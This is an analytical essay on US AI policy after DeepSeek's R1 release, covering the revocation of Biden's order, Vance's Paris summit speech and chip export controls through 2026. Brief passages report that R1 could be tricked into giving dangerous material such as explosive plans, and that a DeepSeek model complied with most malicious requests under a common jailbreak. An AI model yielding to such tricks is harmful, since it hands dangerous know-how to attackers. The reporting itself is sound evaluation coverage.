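| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 49.2% | 48.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | Doctoral-level science | 71.5% | 75.7% |
| Aider-Polyglot | Editing code in several languages | 53.3% | 61.7% |
| SimpleQA | Obscure facts | 30.1% | 47.0% |

R1 roughly matched o1 in mathematics but was clearly behind on factual knowledge and on one of the two programming tests. DeepSeek ran R1's tests itself and took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports, because o1 was hard to access in mainland China. Some independent support came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers without knowing which model wrote them. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model in a ranking that adjusts for writing style. R1 had caught up with a leading American product but not with the best American research, since OpenAI already had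 a newer reasoning model, o3.

R1's safeguards were weaker. Guo and colleagues warned that users could trick it into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that its reasoning ability made those plans more workable. They also warned that anyone with the weights could weaken its protections through further training.

The US government published its own tests on 30 September 2025, in NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI, the renamed AI Safety Institute, compared R1 and two later DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them, and solved over 20 per cent more tasks in software engineering and cybersecurity. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass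 safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. One American model cost 35 per cent less to use, on average, for similar performance.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed that "American AI dominates". But they don't show that DeepSeek was far behind in January, because the American models included GPT-5, which OpenAI released months after R1. The price comparison also doesn't contradict DeepSeek's figure for training costs, since a model can be cheap to train and still cost more to use. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had still risen by nearly 1,000 per cent since January.

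CAISI's next major test of a DeepSeek model gives another reason to be careful with developers' own scores. DeepSeek's figures suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, published in May 2026, used some non-public tests and estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. It also found V4 Pro cheaper to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

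### From the revocation to the "wake-up call"

R1's release and Trump's first decisions on AI took place in the same week, but the public alarm came a week later:

- 20 January: DeepSeek released R1. Trump took office and revoked Biden's AI order.
- 21 January: Trump announced Stargate, a private plan to invest $500 billion in AI data centres, mainly to give OpenAI more computing power.
- 23 January: Trump signed the replacement order. It made David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, one of three officials in charge of writing the action plan.
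- 27 January: American technology shares fell sharply. That evening Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call".
- 28 January: the White House said that the National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek. The US Navy told its members not to use DeepSeek "in any capacity", TechNode (2025) reported.

The fall on 27 January wiped more than $1 trillion off the value of American shares, according to Meyer. Nvidia's share price dropped 17 per cent, cutting its value by about $600 billion. Yasir Atalan explained in CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* that investors feared developers who could train good models cheaply would buy fewer Nvidia chips. Robert Trager of Oxford University told Meyer that investors were also asking why anyone should pay to be first if a "fast follower" could capture many of the gains for much less.

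Trump spoke to House Republicans at his Miami golf resort at 5:33 p.m., according to the White House's *Remarks at a House Republican Conference Dinner in Miami, Florida*. He told them that American companies needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win". But The Hill reported that he said DeepSeek's low costs could be "very much a positive development" because companies might get the same results without spending billions. When a reporter later asked whether DeepSeek was a national security threat, Trump said no and called it "a very good development", as quoted by the Internet Governance Project (2025).

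Trump's officials sounded more worried than he did. Sacks told an interviewer on 28 January that Chinese companies were "hot on our heels" and that the US was three to six months ahead (Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*).

### Sacks's claim that R1 proved Trump right

In a post quoted by Quartz, Sacks immediately argued that R1 showed Trump "was right to rescind the Biden EO", which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

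The Republican platform had promised the revocation months before DeepSeek released either V3 or R1, so neither model can have prompted it. According to The Conference Board, a business research group, Trump's team signalled it again during the transition because they thought the order stifled innovation. Meyer's impression that DeepSeek "blindsided" the administration also suggests officials were not thinking about R1 when they drafted either of Trump's January orders.

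Sacks claimed that R1 had vindicated the revocation, not that it had caused it. For that to be true, Biden's order must have been holding American companies back, but Sacks's post gave no example of a project that the order had delayed or stopped. OpenAI had released o1 while the order was in force, about four months before R1, and Sacks thought that American companies were still ahead. The order's main requirement for those companies was to report on their most powerful models.

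He also wrongly implied that China had not regulated its AI companies. Meyer pointed out that China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for them. DeepSeek built R1 in a country that regulated AI, so R1 is a poor example of what a country can achieve by not regulating. R1 doesn't prove that regulation is harmless either, because Chinese rules differ from Biden's.

The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, offered a similar justification on 28 January when asked about DeepSeek. She accused Biden's officials of doing nothing while China developed it. She then said that Trump believed in restoring American dominance and "that's why" he had signed orders to roll back AI regulation, according to The Tribune. Trump had made the connection the night before, when he told House Republicans that he had revoked Biden's "destructive" AI regulations (The Daily Wire's *'Should Be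 A Wake-Up Call'*).

Only days earlier, administration officials had given different reasons, complaining of "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American technological leadership (quoted in RFID Journal's *DeepSeek Emergence Comes as Trump Focuses on AI*). After 27 January they openly pointed to a Chinese company to defend a decision they had already made, so R1's first visible effect was on how they justified the policy.

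It also gave them an answer to people who worried about catastrophe. A Fox News host played Sacks a 2023 clip of Elon Musk saying there was some chance that AI "will kill us all". Sacks did not need to dispute the warning, because he treated the power of AI as a reason to go faster. He replied that AI was a very powerful technology with military uses, so the United States had to beat China. "We have to do everything we can to win," he said, and he credited Trump with making a start by rescinding Biden's order (MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative site).

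Sacks made much the same argument in July 2026, when the Chinese model Kimi K3 beat leading American systems on several benchmarks. He warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race and used the release to argue for light regulation, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Without R1, another strong Chinese model would probably have served the same purpose eventually.

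### Was R1 a "Sputnik moment"?

Many observers compared R1 with Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which the Soviet Union launched in 1957, when many Americans assumed they were ahead. Both events were surprising public demonstrations by a rival. R1 also seemed to be part of a broader advance, since three other Chinese laboratories announced models around the same time and claimed that these could match o1. Atalan thought the Chinese government had probably coordinated the releases, though he gave no direct evidence.

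Atalan nevertheless rejected the comparison for three reasons. The Soviet Union built Sputnik largely without American help, while DeepSeek relied on American chips and published research. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so American companies could learn from them, but the Soviet Union kept its technology secret. Finally, a satellite launch is a single event, while AI companies overtake one another repeatedly. He did warn that the next Chinese breakthrough could be a true Sputnik moment if the United States failed to invest in infrastructure, encourage open models and revise its export controls.

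Others questioned how surprising DeepSeek's work was. Google had used a mixture of experts in 2020, and DeepSeek published a paper on its own version in January 2024. In a 2025 paper from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI*, Mercer, Spillard and Martin concluded that V3's architecture was not "an out-of-the-blue breakthrough", though they admitted to having the benefit of hindsight.

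These replies are persuasive about the technology, but R1 could still have had a Sputnik-like effect on politicians, few of whom followed the technical research. The comparison does less to explain why they would drop safety rules. Sputnik led the United States to spend heavily on science and create NASA, and a country that fears falling behind can respond in many ways other than deregulating.

### What R1 could still have influenced

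American politicians drew different policy lessons from R1. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, called for stronger export controls. Senator Josh Hawley, also a Republican, introduced a bill to ban all trade in AI technology with China, with fines and prison sentences for offenders. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the House's AI task force, said that companies needed "clarity as soon as possible". The law firm Mintz collected several of these reactions in *DeepSeek's Rise Creates Urgency and Uncertainty for President Trump's AI Agenda*. Mintz thought that R1 called Trump's hands-off approach into question and could help those in the White House who believed that winning required some regulation, including controls on what American companies could export.

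Both parties were alarmed. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, said, "If America falls behind China on AI, we will fall behind everywhere." This agreement may have made it harder for Democrats to defend anything that Republicans could describe as slowing American companies. But Mintz saw no sign that Congress planned to speed up AI legislation, so in these first days lawmakers did more to agree with the administration about the threat than to help it in practice.

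R1 probably also increased the sense of urgency. It had shaken a consensus that the United States was well ahead, according to Axios' *White House "looking into" national security implications of DeepSeek's AI* (2025). A delay of a few months for safety testing seems much more dangerous to someone who accepts Sacks's estimate of a three-to-six-month lead than to someone who thinks the lead is several years.

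R1 also gave opponents of regulation a memorable example. They had warned for years that China might catch up, and now they could point to an app at the top of the download charts and a trillion-dollar fall in share prices. The free-market R Street Institute had criticised Biden's order before R1's release. In February it cited the "DeepSeek moment" in urging the left to give up "fear-based rhetoric" and heavy regulation of AI (R Street Institute's *Ramifications of China's DeepSeek Moment, Part 3*). It also told conservatives to stop threatening large technology companies and to moderate their opposition to skilled immigration. R1 made the institute's existing argument more urgent without changing its view of Biden's order.

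At the end of January officials still had to write the action plan and decide what to do with the AI Safety Institute.

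## February 2025: Vance's speech at the Paris summit

On 11 February 2025, two weeks after Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call", Vice President JD Vance explained the new administration's AI policy to foreign governments at a summit in Paris. If DeepSeek's R1 model had turned American officials against safety rules, one of the first signs should appear in this speech. Yet Vance mentioned neither DeepSeek nor China, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). He told the delegates that they worried too much about safety, but most of his reasons had nothing to do with Chinese competition.

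### France had already changed the subject

Vance spoke at the third summit in the series that began at Bletchley Park. The first two, at Bletchley and in Seoul, had concentrated on the dangers of the most capable models. France called its meeting the AI Action Summit, and Laura Caroli explained in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that "action" meant getting people to adopt AI. More than 1,000 people came to Paris, whereas Britain had limited its summit to 100. At the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in French AI.

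Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attended the summit, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had "excised" discussions of risk. Companies and researchers presented their work on security threats in hotels around the city. About 100 experts had written the new International AI Safety Report with support from France and other countries, but the organisers confined discussion of it to a back room.

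France chose the new name when it took on the summit, so R1, released three weeks before the delegates arrived, cannot have prompted it. France's government was also unlike Trump's. Macron seems to have wanted investors to believe that France could build AI too ("We're in the race," he said). His example supports the general idea that competition between countries can push safety aside, although France was trying to catch up with the United States as well as China. Ó hÉigeartaigh thought the summit also reflected "post-election political realities", so Trump's victory may have influenced its tone before Vance spoke.

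### Vance's arguments

Vance argued first for economic growth. He compared AI to the steam engine and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry "just as it's taking off". He delivered the speech's best-known line as part of this argument, saying that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories.

Vance also credited America's lead in AI to "an open regulatory environment". This is hard to reconcile with David Sacks's claim two weeks earlier that Biden's order, which was in force for almost 15 months, had hamstrung American companies.

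Vance complained about free speech in Europe and the costs that American companies faced there. He criticised the European Union's Digital Services Act for making companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation", and its privacy law, the GDPR, for burdening small firms with endless compliance costs. Neither is an AI safety law, and he did not name the EU's AI Act, which had taken effect the previous August. His dispute with Europe also extended beyond AI. He had raised the idea of rethinking American commitments to NATO if Europe cracked down on Elon Musk's social network X, according to the Associated Press report *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe*, published in the Los Angeles Times.

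Vance attacked safety rules most directly when he discussed large technology companies. He said the people demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often those who already had "an incumbent advantage in the market". When such a company asks for safety rules, he argued, governments should check whether the rules would help the public or the company. This is a standard worry, known as regulatory capture, and it is reasonable in principle because a giant company can afford lawyers and safety tests that a start-up cannot.

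People who took AI risk seriously thought Vance had applied the argument about regulatory capture badly. Peter Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, objected that the largest technology companies generally lobbied against regulation. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI partly so that people would take his views more seriously, shared Vance's concern about capture. But he pointed out in his *Emergency blog post* that big companies were not the only ones warning of serious risks. Company leaders were also still raising the alarm under Trump, even though they had little incentive to do so.

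Vance accused governments, businesses and non-profit organisations of using AI to advance "ahistorical social agendas". He cited image generators that had depicted George Washington as black and American soldiers of the First World War as women. He promised that American AI would be free from ideological bias and would never restrict free speech. The Republican platform and Trump's replacement order had contained similar complaints.

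Vance also promised that AI would make workers more productive and would "never replace human beings", and that American workers would have a say in major policy decisions. Wildeford saw no solid evidence that AI would never replace people, since a machine that can do everything a person can, better and more cheaply, will generally replace the person. Brundage noticed that Vance had sided on this point with the economic populists in Trump's coalition rather than its technology investors. This part of the speech has little to do with safety rules, but in it Vance dismissed the fear of job loss, another reason people might want AI to develop more slowly.

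Vance talked about foreign rivals only in the part of his speech on authoritarian governments. He said some of these regimes had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He warned other countries against buying their cheap, subsidised technology, "from CCTV to 5G equipment". He plainly meant China, whose companies sell both.

### How much of the case rested on China

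The passage on authoritarian governments takes up about 230 of the speech's 2,364 words, or roughly a tenth. Vance spent about as long on European regulation of American technology companies.

Even in that passage, Vance used China only as a reason to protect American technology and avoid Chinese suppliers, not as a reason to drop safety rules. Someone could accept all of this and still want American companies to test their models for dangerous abilities. The argument that competition with China justifies dropping safety rules also requires that those rules would slow American companies enough for China to overtake them, and Vance never quite made that claim.

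He came closest at the end of the speech. The previous day he had held a sword that belonged to the Marquis de Lafayette, the French hero of the American Revolution. He said such weapons were dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity" in the right ones. If countries held themselves back on AI, he said, they would alter the future of the project that Lafayette and the American founders had begun. A listener already worried about China could easily take "the wrong hands" to mean China's.

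Vance may have had diplomatic reasons for leaving China out of his speech. Chinese Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing attended the summit on behalf of President Xi Jinping. Vance was also trying to persuade Europeans, who might not have cared whether America or China came first. Sacks and the White House press secretary had both talked openly about China when they defended Trump's policy to Americans in January. The omission therefore shows that Vance could make a complete case against the safety framing without citing Chinese competition, but not that he was unconcerned about it.

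Some of Vance's supporters linked his speech to competition with China more directly than he had, which made it seem more about China than it was. The R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published the same day, warned that excessive regulation of American companies would let autocratic governments "fill the void", and cited the "DeepSeek moment" as a wake-up call. Wesley Hodges (2025), in the conservative Daily Signal article *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, wrote that Vance had put three audiences on notice: the Chinese Communist Party, the European Union and Big Tech.

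### What the headlines left out

Vance did treat AI as potentially dangerous, at least in an adversary's hands. He promised to protect "American AI and chip technologies from theft and misuse" and to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities "that threaten all of our people". Near the end he also said that his approach did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but that "focus matters".

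Brundage found this encouraging. Vance had listed AI separately from chips, so Brundage presumed that Vance meant to protect the weights of American models, or the code and trade secrets behind them. Brundage called security "the new safety", a neglected problem that both parties might agree to work on because it had no ideological associations.

Brundage also suggested that Vance might accept safety rules if they were light, dealt only with the most extreme risks and did not favour large companies. This is a generous reading. Brundage reached it largely by elimination, from the risks Vance had played down, and he admitted that Vance never quite said he was open to any new regulation. The administration later kept the AI Safety Institute's testing work when it renamed the institute, which gives the reading some support. But the tests were voluntary, so they are better evidence that officials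 still cared about some extreme risks than that they would accept binding rules.

### The declaration and the refusals to sign

The summit's declaration, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), contains little about catastrophic risk. At Bletchley, governments had acknowledged that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. In Paris they praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted the voluntary commitments companies had made there, and affirmed that AI should be "safe, secure and trustworthy". But the only specific danger they promised to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity". Most of their priorities concerned wider access to AI, jobs, energy use and international cooperation.

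Vance's speech cannot have weakened the summit declaration, because EU governments had endorsed the text on 6 February, five days before he spoke, according to the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025). American negotiators may have influenced it earlier. Ó hÉigeartaigh cited a report in the Times that the United States had insisted that the declaration not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The published version mentions the environment and several UN initiatives, so if the Times was right, the French organisers ignored two of the three demands. It does not mention existential risk, but the organisers may have left that out without American pressure, since speakers at the summit had treated it as science fiction from the opening address onwards.

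Fifty-eight countries, including China and India, signed the summit's declaration, as did the European Union and the African Union Commission. The United States and Britain declined. Neither government appears to have refused because the declaration was too strict about safety, although Semafor's headline, *US, UK refuse to sign AI safety declaration at international summit* (2025), gave the impression that they had rejected a safety agreement.

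American officials reportedly disliked the summit declaration's emphasis on multilateral institutions, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. These objections fit the coalition explanation of the 2025 turn better than the China explanation. Trump made the same kind of complaint when he revoked Biden's orders on his first day. And China had agreed to the declaration, so the Americans could hardly object that it would commit them to something their rival had rejected.

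The British government said almost the opposite, that the declaration did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security". A Downing Street spokesperson denied that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US" in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment*, however, attributed the refusal partly to strategic alignment with the United States and partly to Britain's existing preference for less cautious regulation than the EU's.

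The Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, urged countries not to sign the summit declaration because it found the text vague and unambitious. Wildeford, another safety advocate, was glad that Britain and the United States had not signed. The American refusal is therefore poor evidence of hostility to safety, and Vance's speech is much better evidence of it.

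### Vance's view before R1

Vance had warned about regulatory capture at least six months before DeepSeek released R1. On 11 July 2024, as a senator for Ohio, he attended a Senate Commerce Committee hearing on privacy and AI, *The Need to Protect Americans' Privacy and the AI Accelerant* (2024). The same day, Axios (2024) reported him saying that he was sceptical of AI regulation because it would entrench the big technology companies. The Republican Party had promised on 8 July to repeal Biden's AI order, and Trump chose Vance as his running mate on 15 July.

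At the time, GZERO Media's *Vance offers AI contradictions* described Vance as a former venture capitalist with strong ties to Silicon Valley who was also fiercely critical of Big Tech. The capture argument, that safety rules protect giant companies from competition, removes much of the contradiction. If it is right, opposing the rules hurts the giants and helps start-ups and the venture capitalists who invest in them. Andreessen had made this argument in his June 2023 essay. Vance may have got it from investors like Andreessen or from his own experience in venture capital.

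Vance therefore cannot have got his most direct argument against safety rules from R1. The extinction warnings of 2023 are a more likely source. Executives of leading AI companies had signed the public statement on extinction risk, and without such appeals from inside the industry, Vance would have had much less reason to suspect big companies of using safety as a pretext.

Vance's Paris speech gives the overreach explanation some support, but not quite in its usual form. He complained about who was asking for regulation and what they stood to gain, not that their warnings were too extreme. He could have made the same accusation if the same companies had asked for safety rules in more moderate language.

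### Did the speech cause the turn, announce it or export it?

Trump had made the main decisions in January, and Vance referred to the replacement order when he described the action plan. The R Street Institute, which admired the speech, said it "concludes a rapid one-month course-correction" in American policy. Rumours were already going round the summit that the US AI Safety Institute would soon drop "safety" from its name.

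Vance was therefore announcing a change that Trump had begun, though he may also have strengthened it. The White House was collecting public comments for its action plan at the time, and any company preparing a comment now knew how the vice president talked about safety. In March Michael Richards (2025), of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift". But the Chamber said Vance's points matched its own goals, so he had probably encouraged its members without needing to change their minds.

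Vance invited other countries to follow the American model and said that the United States "cannot and will not accept" tighter foreign controls on its technology companies. European leaders' immediate responses are hard to attribute to his speech. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, spoke straight after him (he had left the room) and promised to "cut red tape". She also announced that a European AI investment programme had reached €200 billion, which her officials must have arranged beforehand. She still insisted that AI "has to be safe", and Macron defended the need for rules. European leaders were already moving towards Vance's position, but had not adopted it.

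In Seoul many AI companies had promised to publish frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities in their models. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Musk's company xAI made new commitments in the run-up to Paris, according to Wildeford, although the French developer Mistral did not. No company presented its framework at the summit. They talked about innovation and new products instead, so in those weeks their public statements changed more than their commitments did.

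### DeepSeek, investors or the safety movement?

Some safety advocates blamed DeepSeek for the collapse of the summit process. They argued that Western governments panicked because they saw R1 as a sign that a rival was refusing to cooperate. In their view, officials then treated even a modest request, such as asking companies to report their largest training runs, as if it would mean losing to China. These advocates also thought Vance was repeating the arguments of Andreessen and other investors.

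DeepSeek's R1 may have made the mood in Paris more urgent, but it does not explain most of what Vance said. His remarks on start-ups, incumbents and the dangers of regulation resemble arguments investors had been making since 2023. This doesn't prove that investors persuaded him, since Vance was a former venture capitalist and could have believed those arguments already.

Brian Chau, who writes the newsletter From the New World, supported Vance and blamed the safety movement. He argued that the movement had heavily influenced Biden's policy, and that its calls for a pause and its talk of "human extinction" showed what it really wanted. He also said two billionaires had paid for almost all of it: Dustin Moskovitz, the main funder of Open Philanthropy, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency entrepreneur who went to prison for fraud. Bankman-Fried had also been a major investor in Anthropic,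 which Chau called the AI company most aggressive in seeking safety rules. To Chau, this looked like an alliance between campaigners and a company that would profit from regulation.

The investment in Anthropic was real, but it does not prove that the company supported safety rules in order to harm its competitors. Chau's article is more useful as evidence of what Vance's supporters were angry about. Chau said that several people in the industry had asked him beforehand what he hoped to hear, and that Vance "exceeded all expectations". He mentioned China only briefly, complaining that European and British regulators had weakened American companies to China's benefit. He cited DeepSeek's R1 as an example of what small developers could achieve and used it to argue for helping start-ups, but he based his case against the safety movement on its funders, its allies and its warnings of extinction.

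Wildeford doubted that the new mood would last. He wrote that the consensus about AI had been different in each of the previous four years, and he expected it to be quite different again in 2026. A rivalry ongoing since 2017 does not easily explain yearly changes in opinion, although a sudden shock such as R1 might explain one of them.

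## Chip export controls after DeepSeek, 2025 and 2026

In Paris, Vance promised to stop adversaries from acquiring AI capabilities that threatened Americans. The easiest way to do that was to limit their access to advanced chips, so chip policy is a good test of whether fear of China caused the 2025 turn. Trump's officials protected America's lead in chips for a few months, but from July 2025 they approved sales of increasingly powerful Nvidia chips to Chinese companies.

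### The diffusion rule

Biden's Commerce Department announced the diffusion rule on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1 and Trump took office. Officials suspected that Chinese companies were getting around the earlier controls by renting computing power in foreign data centres or using shell companies to build data centres abroad, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025). Since 2023 the United States had required licences for chip sales to several countries besides China, including the United Arab Emirates, but each deal took months. The Emirati company G42 got Nvidia chips only after selling its holdings in Chinese firms and removing its Huawei equipment.

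The new rule replaced this bargaining with standard terms for three groups of countries. The limits come from the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025):

- Eighteen close allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could buy as many chips as they liked.
- Most other countries could each import the equivalent of 50,000 advanced chips, or 100,000 if their governments signed a security agreement with the United States. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips did not count towards the limit. A local company that met strict security standards could apply for a separate allowance of up to 320,000 chips over two years.
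- China, Russia and other adversaries could buy almost none, as before.

An American cloud company such as Microsoft could get blanket permission to build data centres in the middle group of countries if it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States and put no more than 7 per cent in any one of those countries.

The rule also restricted exports of the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Biden had used the same threshold for his reporting requirement, and no existing model had reached it. Companies that stored such weights abroad would have to protect them from theft. Officials exempted all open weights, and the threshold would rise automatically as open models improved.

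Biden's officials justified all this by citing the danger that hostile governments would use AI for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. They also wanted the world's AI to run "on American rails". They saw no conflict between preventing misuse and winning customers, and thought foreign buyers would accept American security standards to get American chips.

Oracle called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". Oracle and Nvidia argued that countries in the middle group would buy from Chinese suppliers instead, and Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* warned that the limits would dramatically shrink the market for American chips. Officials replied that China had few chips to sell. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centres outside China with its own advanced AI chips, and Chinese companies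 were still smuggling foreign chips into China.

Some Republicans attacked the rule, but on 2 January the Republican-chaired House committee on China had "strongly encourage[d]" Biden's officials to go ahead with it. Companies had until 15 May to comply, unless Trump changed the rule first (Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*).

### Two lessons from R1

R1 gave both critics and supporters of the chip controls new arguments. Critics could say that the controls had failed, or even that they had led Chinese engineers to use chips more efficiently. The second claim was plausible, since DeepSeek had designed its training methods partly around the slow connections between H800 chips. Supporters drew the opposite conclusion, and within days of R1's release John Moolenaar, the chairman of the House committee, called for stricter controls.

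Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the most detailed case for tightening export controls. His essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* argued that V3's low training cost was normal. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold each year, so matching the leading American models of a year earlier should have cost three or four times less. V3 was somewhat worse than those models, which he counted as another factor of two. A model about eight times cheaper would therefore have been on trend, and he thought V3 was "on-trend at best". He considered it new and important that a Chinese company had reached this point first.

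Amodei also argued that cheaper training would not make chips less important, because companies usually spend the savings on a better model. He predicted that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would need millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could get that many chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might pull ahead by putting more of its effort into military uses. If it could not, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, because AI systems could help build better AI systems.

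DeepSeek reportedly owned about 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, worth around $1 billion. Amodei thought the largest American developers had only two or three times as many, so DeepSeek was a poor example of a company succeeding with few chips. Its chips reportedly included H800s, which it had probably bought before the 2023 ban, and H20s, which were still legal. It reportedly also had H100s, and Amodei wrote that if so, someone must have smuggled them. He concluded that the controls were working, because if they weren't, DeepSeek would have owned only the best chips. He wanted the government to ban the H20 as well.

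Amodei had a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. He also admitted that he could not confirm the figure of 50,000 chips, and Nvidia maintained that DeepSeek had complied fully with the export rules. The mixture of chips could equally suggest that the controls had been too slow, since DeepSeek had been able to buy many of the chips legally. But Amodei was right to doubt that the controls had helped China. American developers also wanted to save money, so they had good reason to look for the same efficiencies. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that his biggest barrier is access to more chips.

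Both lessons were about what China should be allowed to buy, and neither gave American companies a reason to test their models less.

### From the H20 ban to the H200 sales

In the spring of 2025 Trump's officials mostly tightened the controls. In March they blacklisted 42 more Chinese organisations, according to *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a report by the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress. In April they stopped sales of the H20 by requiring Nvidia to get a licence. Nvidia had designed this chip for China after the government banned the H800. The H20 had fewer processing cores than the H100 but very fast memory, which made it more useful for running models than for training them. Amodei had asked for this ban three months earlier, and it fits the theory that R1 had made officials more afraid of China.

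In May 2025 the Trump administration warned that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips would violate American export rules, because it believed Huawei had developed the chips illegally. But that month it also dropped Biden's diffusion rule, before companies had to comply with it. This ended the planned limits on Chinese companies' use of data centres in other countries.

The H20 ban lasted only three months. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that in July the administration assured Nvidia it could resume sales. In August officials approved the H20 and a similar chip made by AMD, on condition that the government receive 15 per cent of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service noted two possible legal problems. The US Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute forbids the Commerce Department's export control bureau from charging fees for export licences.

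Officials also used export controls as leverage in trade talks. They had begun to require licences for the software that Chinese companies use to design chips, but dropped the requirement in July after China agreed to resume exports of rare earth magnets. Former officials objected that the administration was trading national security for trade concessions or revenue. Earlier administrations had refused to negotiate with China over export controls.

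In December 2025, after a summit with Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, Trump went further and said he would allow approved Chinese customers to buy the H200 (Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). The H200 is a powerful chip for both training and running advanced models. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering H200 export applications case by case. The chips would pass through the United States so that the government could collect a 25 per cent tariff, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

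Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China's own government was partly responsible. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that it did not approve the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, until August. On the American side, three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

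Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the three months to 25 October. On 17 November it announced that it had stopped shipping them, although Trump's permission for the sales still stood. Colette Kress, the interim chief executive, gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Nvidia's new chairman as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace".

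### Huang's testimony in December 2026

American investigators suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed denied it. On 3 December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met members of the Senate Banking Committee.

Huang had long denied that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's most advanced chips into China, but he told the senators that he believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. He had learned in 2024 that the government was investigating Megaspeed, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). Nvidia later discovered that Megaspeed did not want Nvidia to look into some of the chips in its data centres, and stopped selling to the company in June 2025. Huang maintained that Nvidia obeyed the export rules but could not control where its chips went after the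 sale.

Huang's admission weakens one part of Amodei's case, the claim that the controls were closing their loopholes. It doesn't show whether China could smuggle chips by the million, because Huang didn't indicate the quantity.

Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that Chinese developers were also gaining remote access to advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Biden's diffusion rule was meant to solve this problem, among others. It might not have done so, but Trump's officials had dropped it without replacing it with a comparable worldwide system.

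Scott described AI as a race that the United States must not lose, and wanted the door to China "slammed shut". Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, agreed with him about chips and asked why the government had let Huang put national security at risk. She also wanted to "rein in unlimited development" of AI. Her position shows that an American politician can fear China's use of AI and still want stricter rules at home.

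The White House was much friendlier to Huang. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump had phoned him twice while he was away from Nvidia, and that Vance had offered to have officials reassure the company's board about his return. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

### Winning by selling American technology

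Trump's officials let China buy the chips it needed most, which is odd if they had dropped safety rules because they feared that China would overtake the United States. Their best answer is that "winning" means having most of the world use American technology, rather than having the most capable model.

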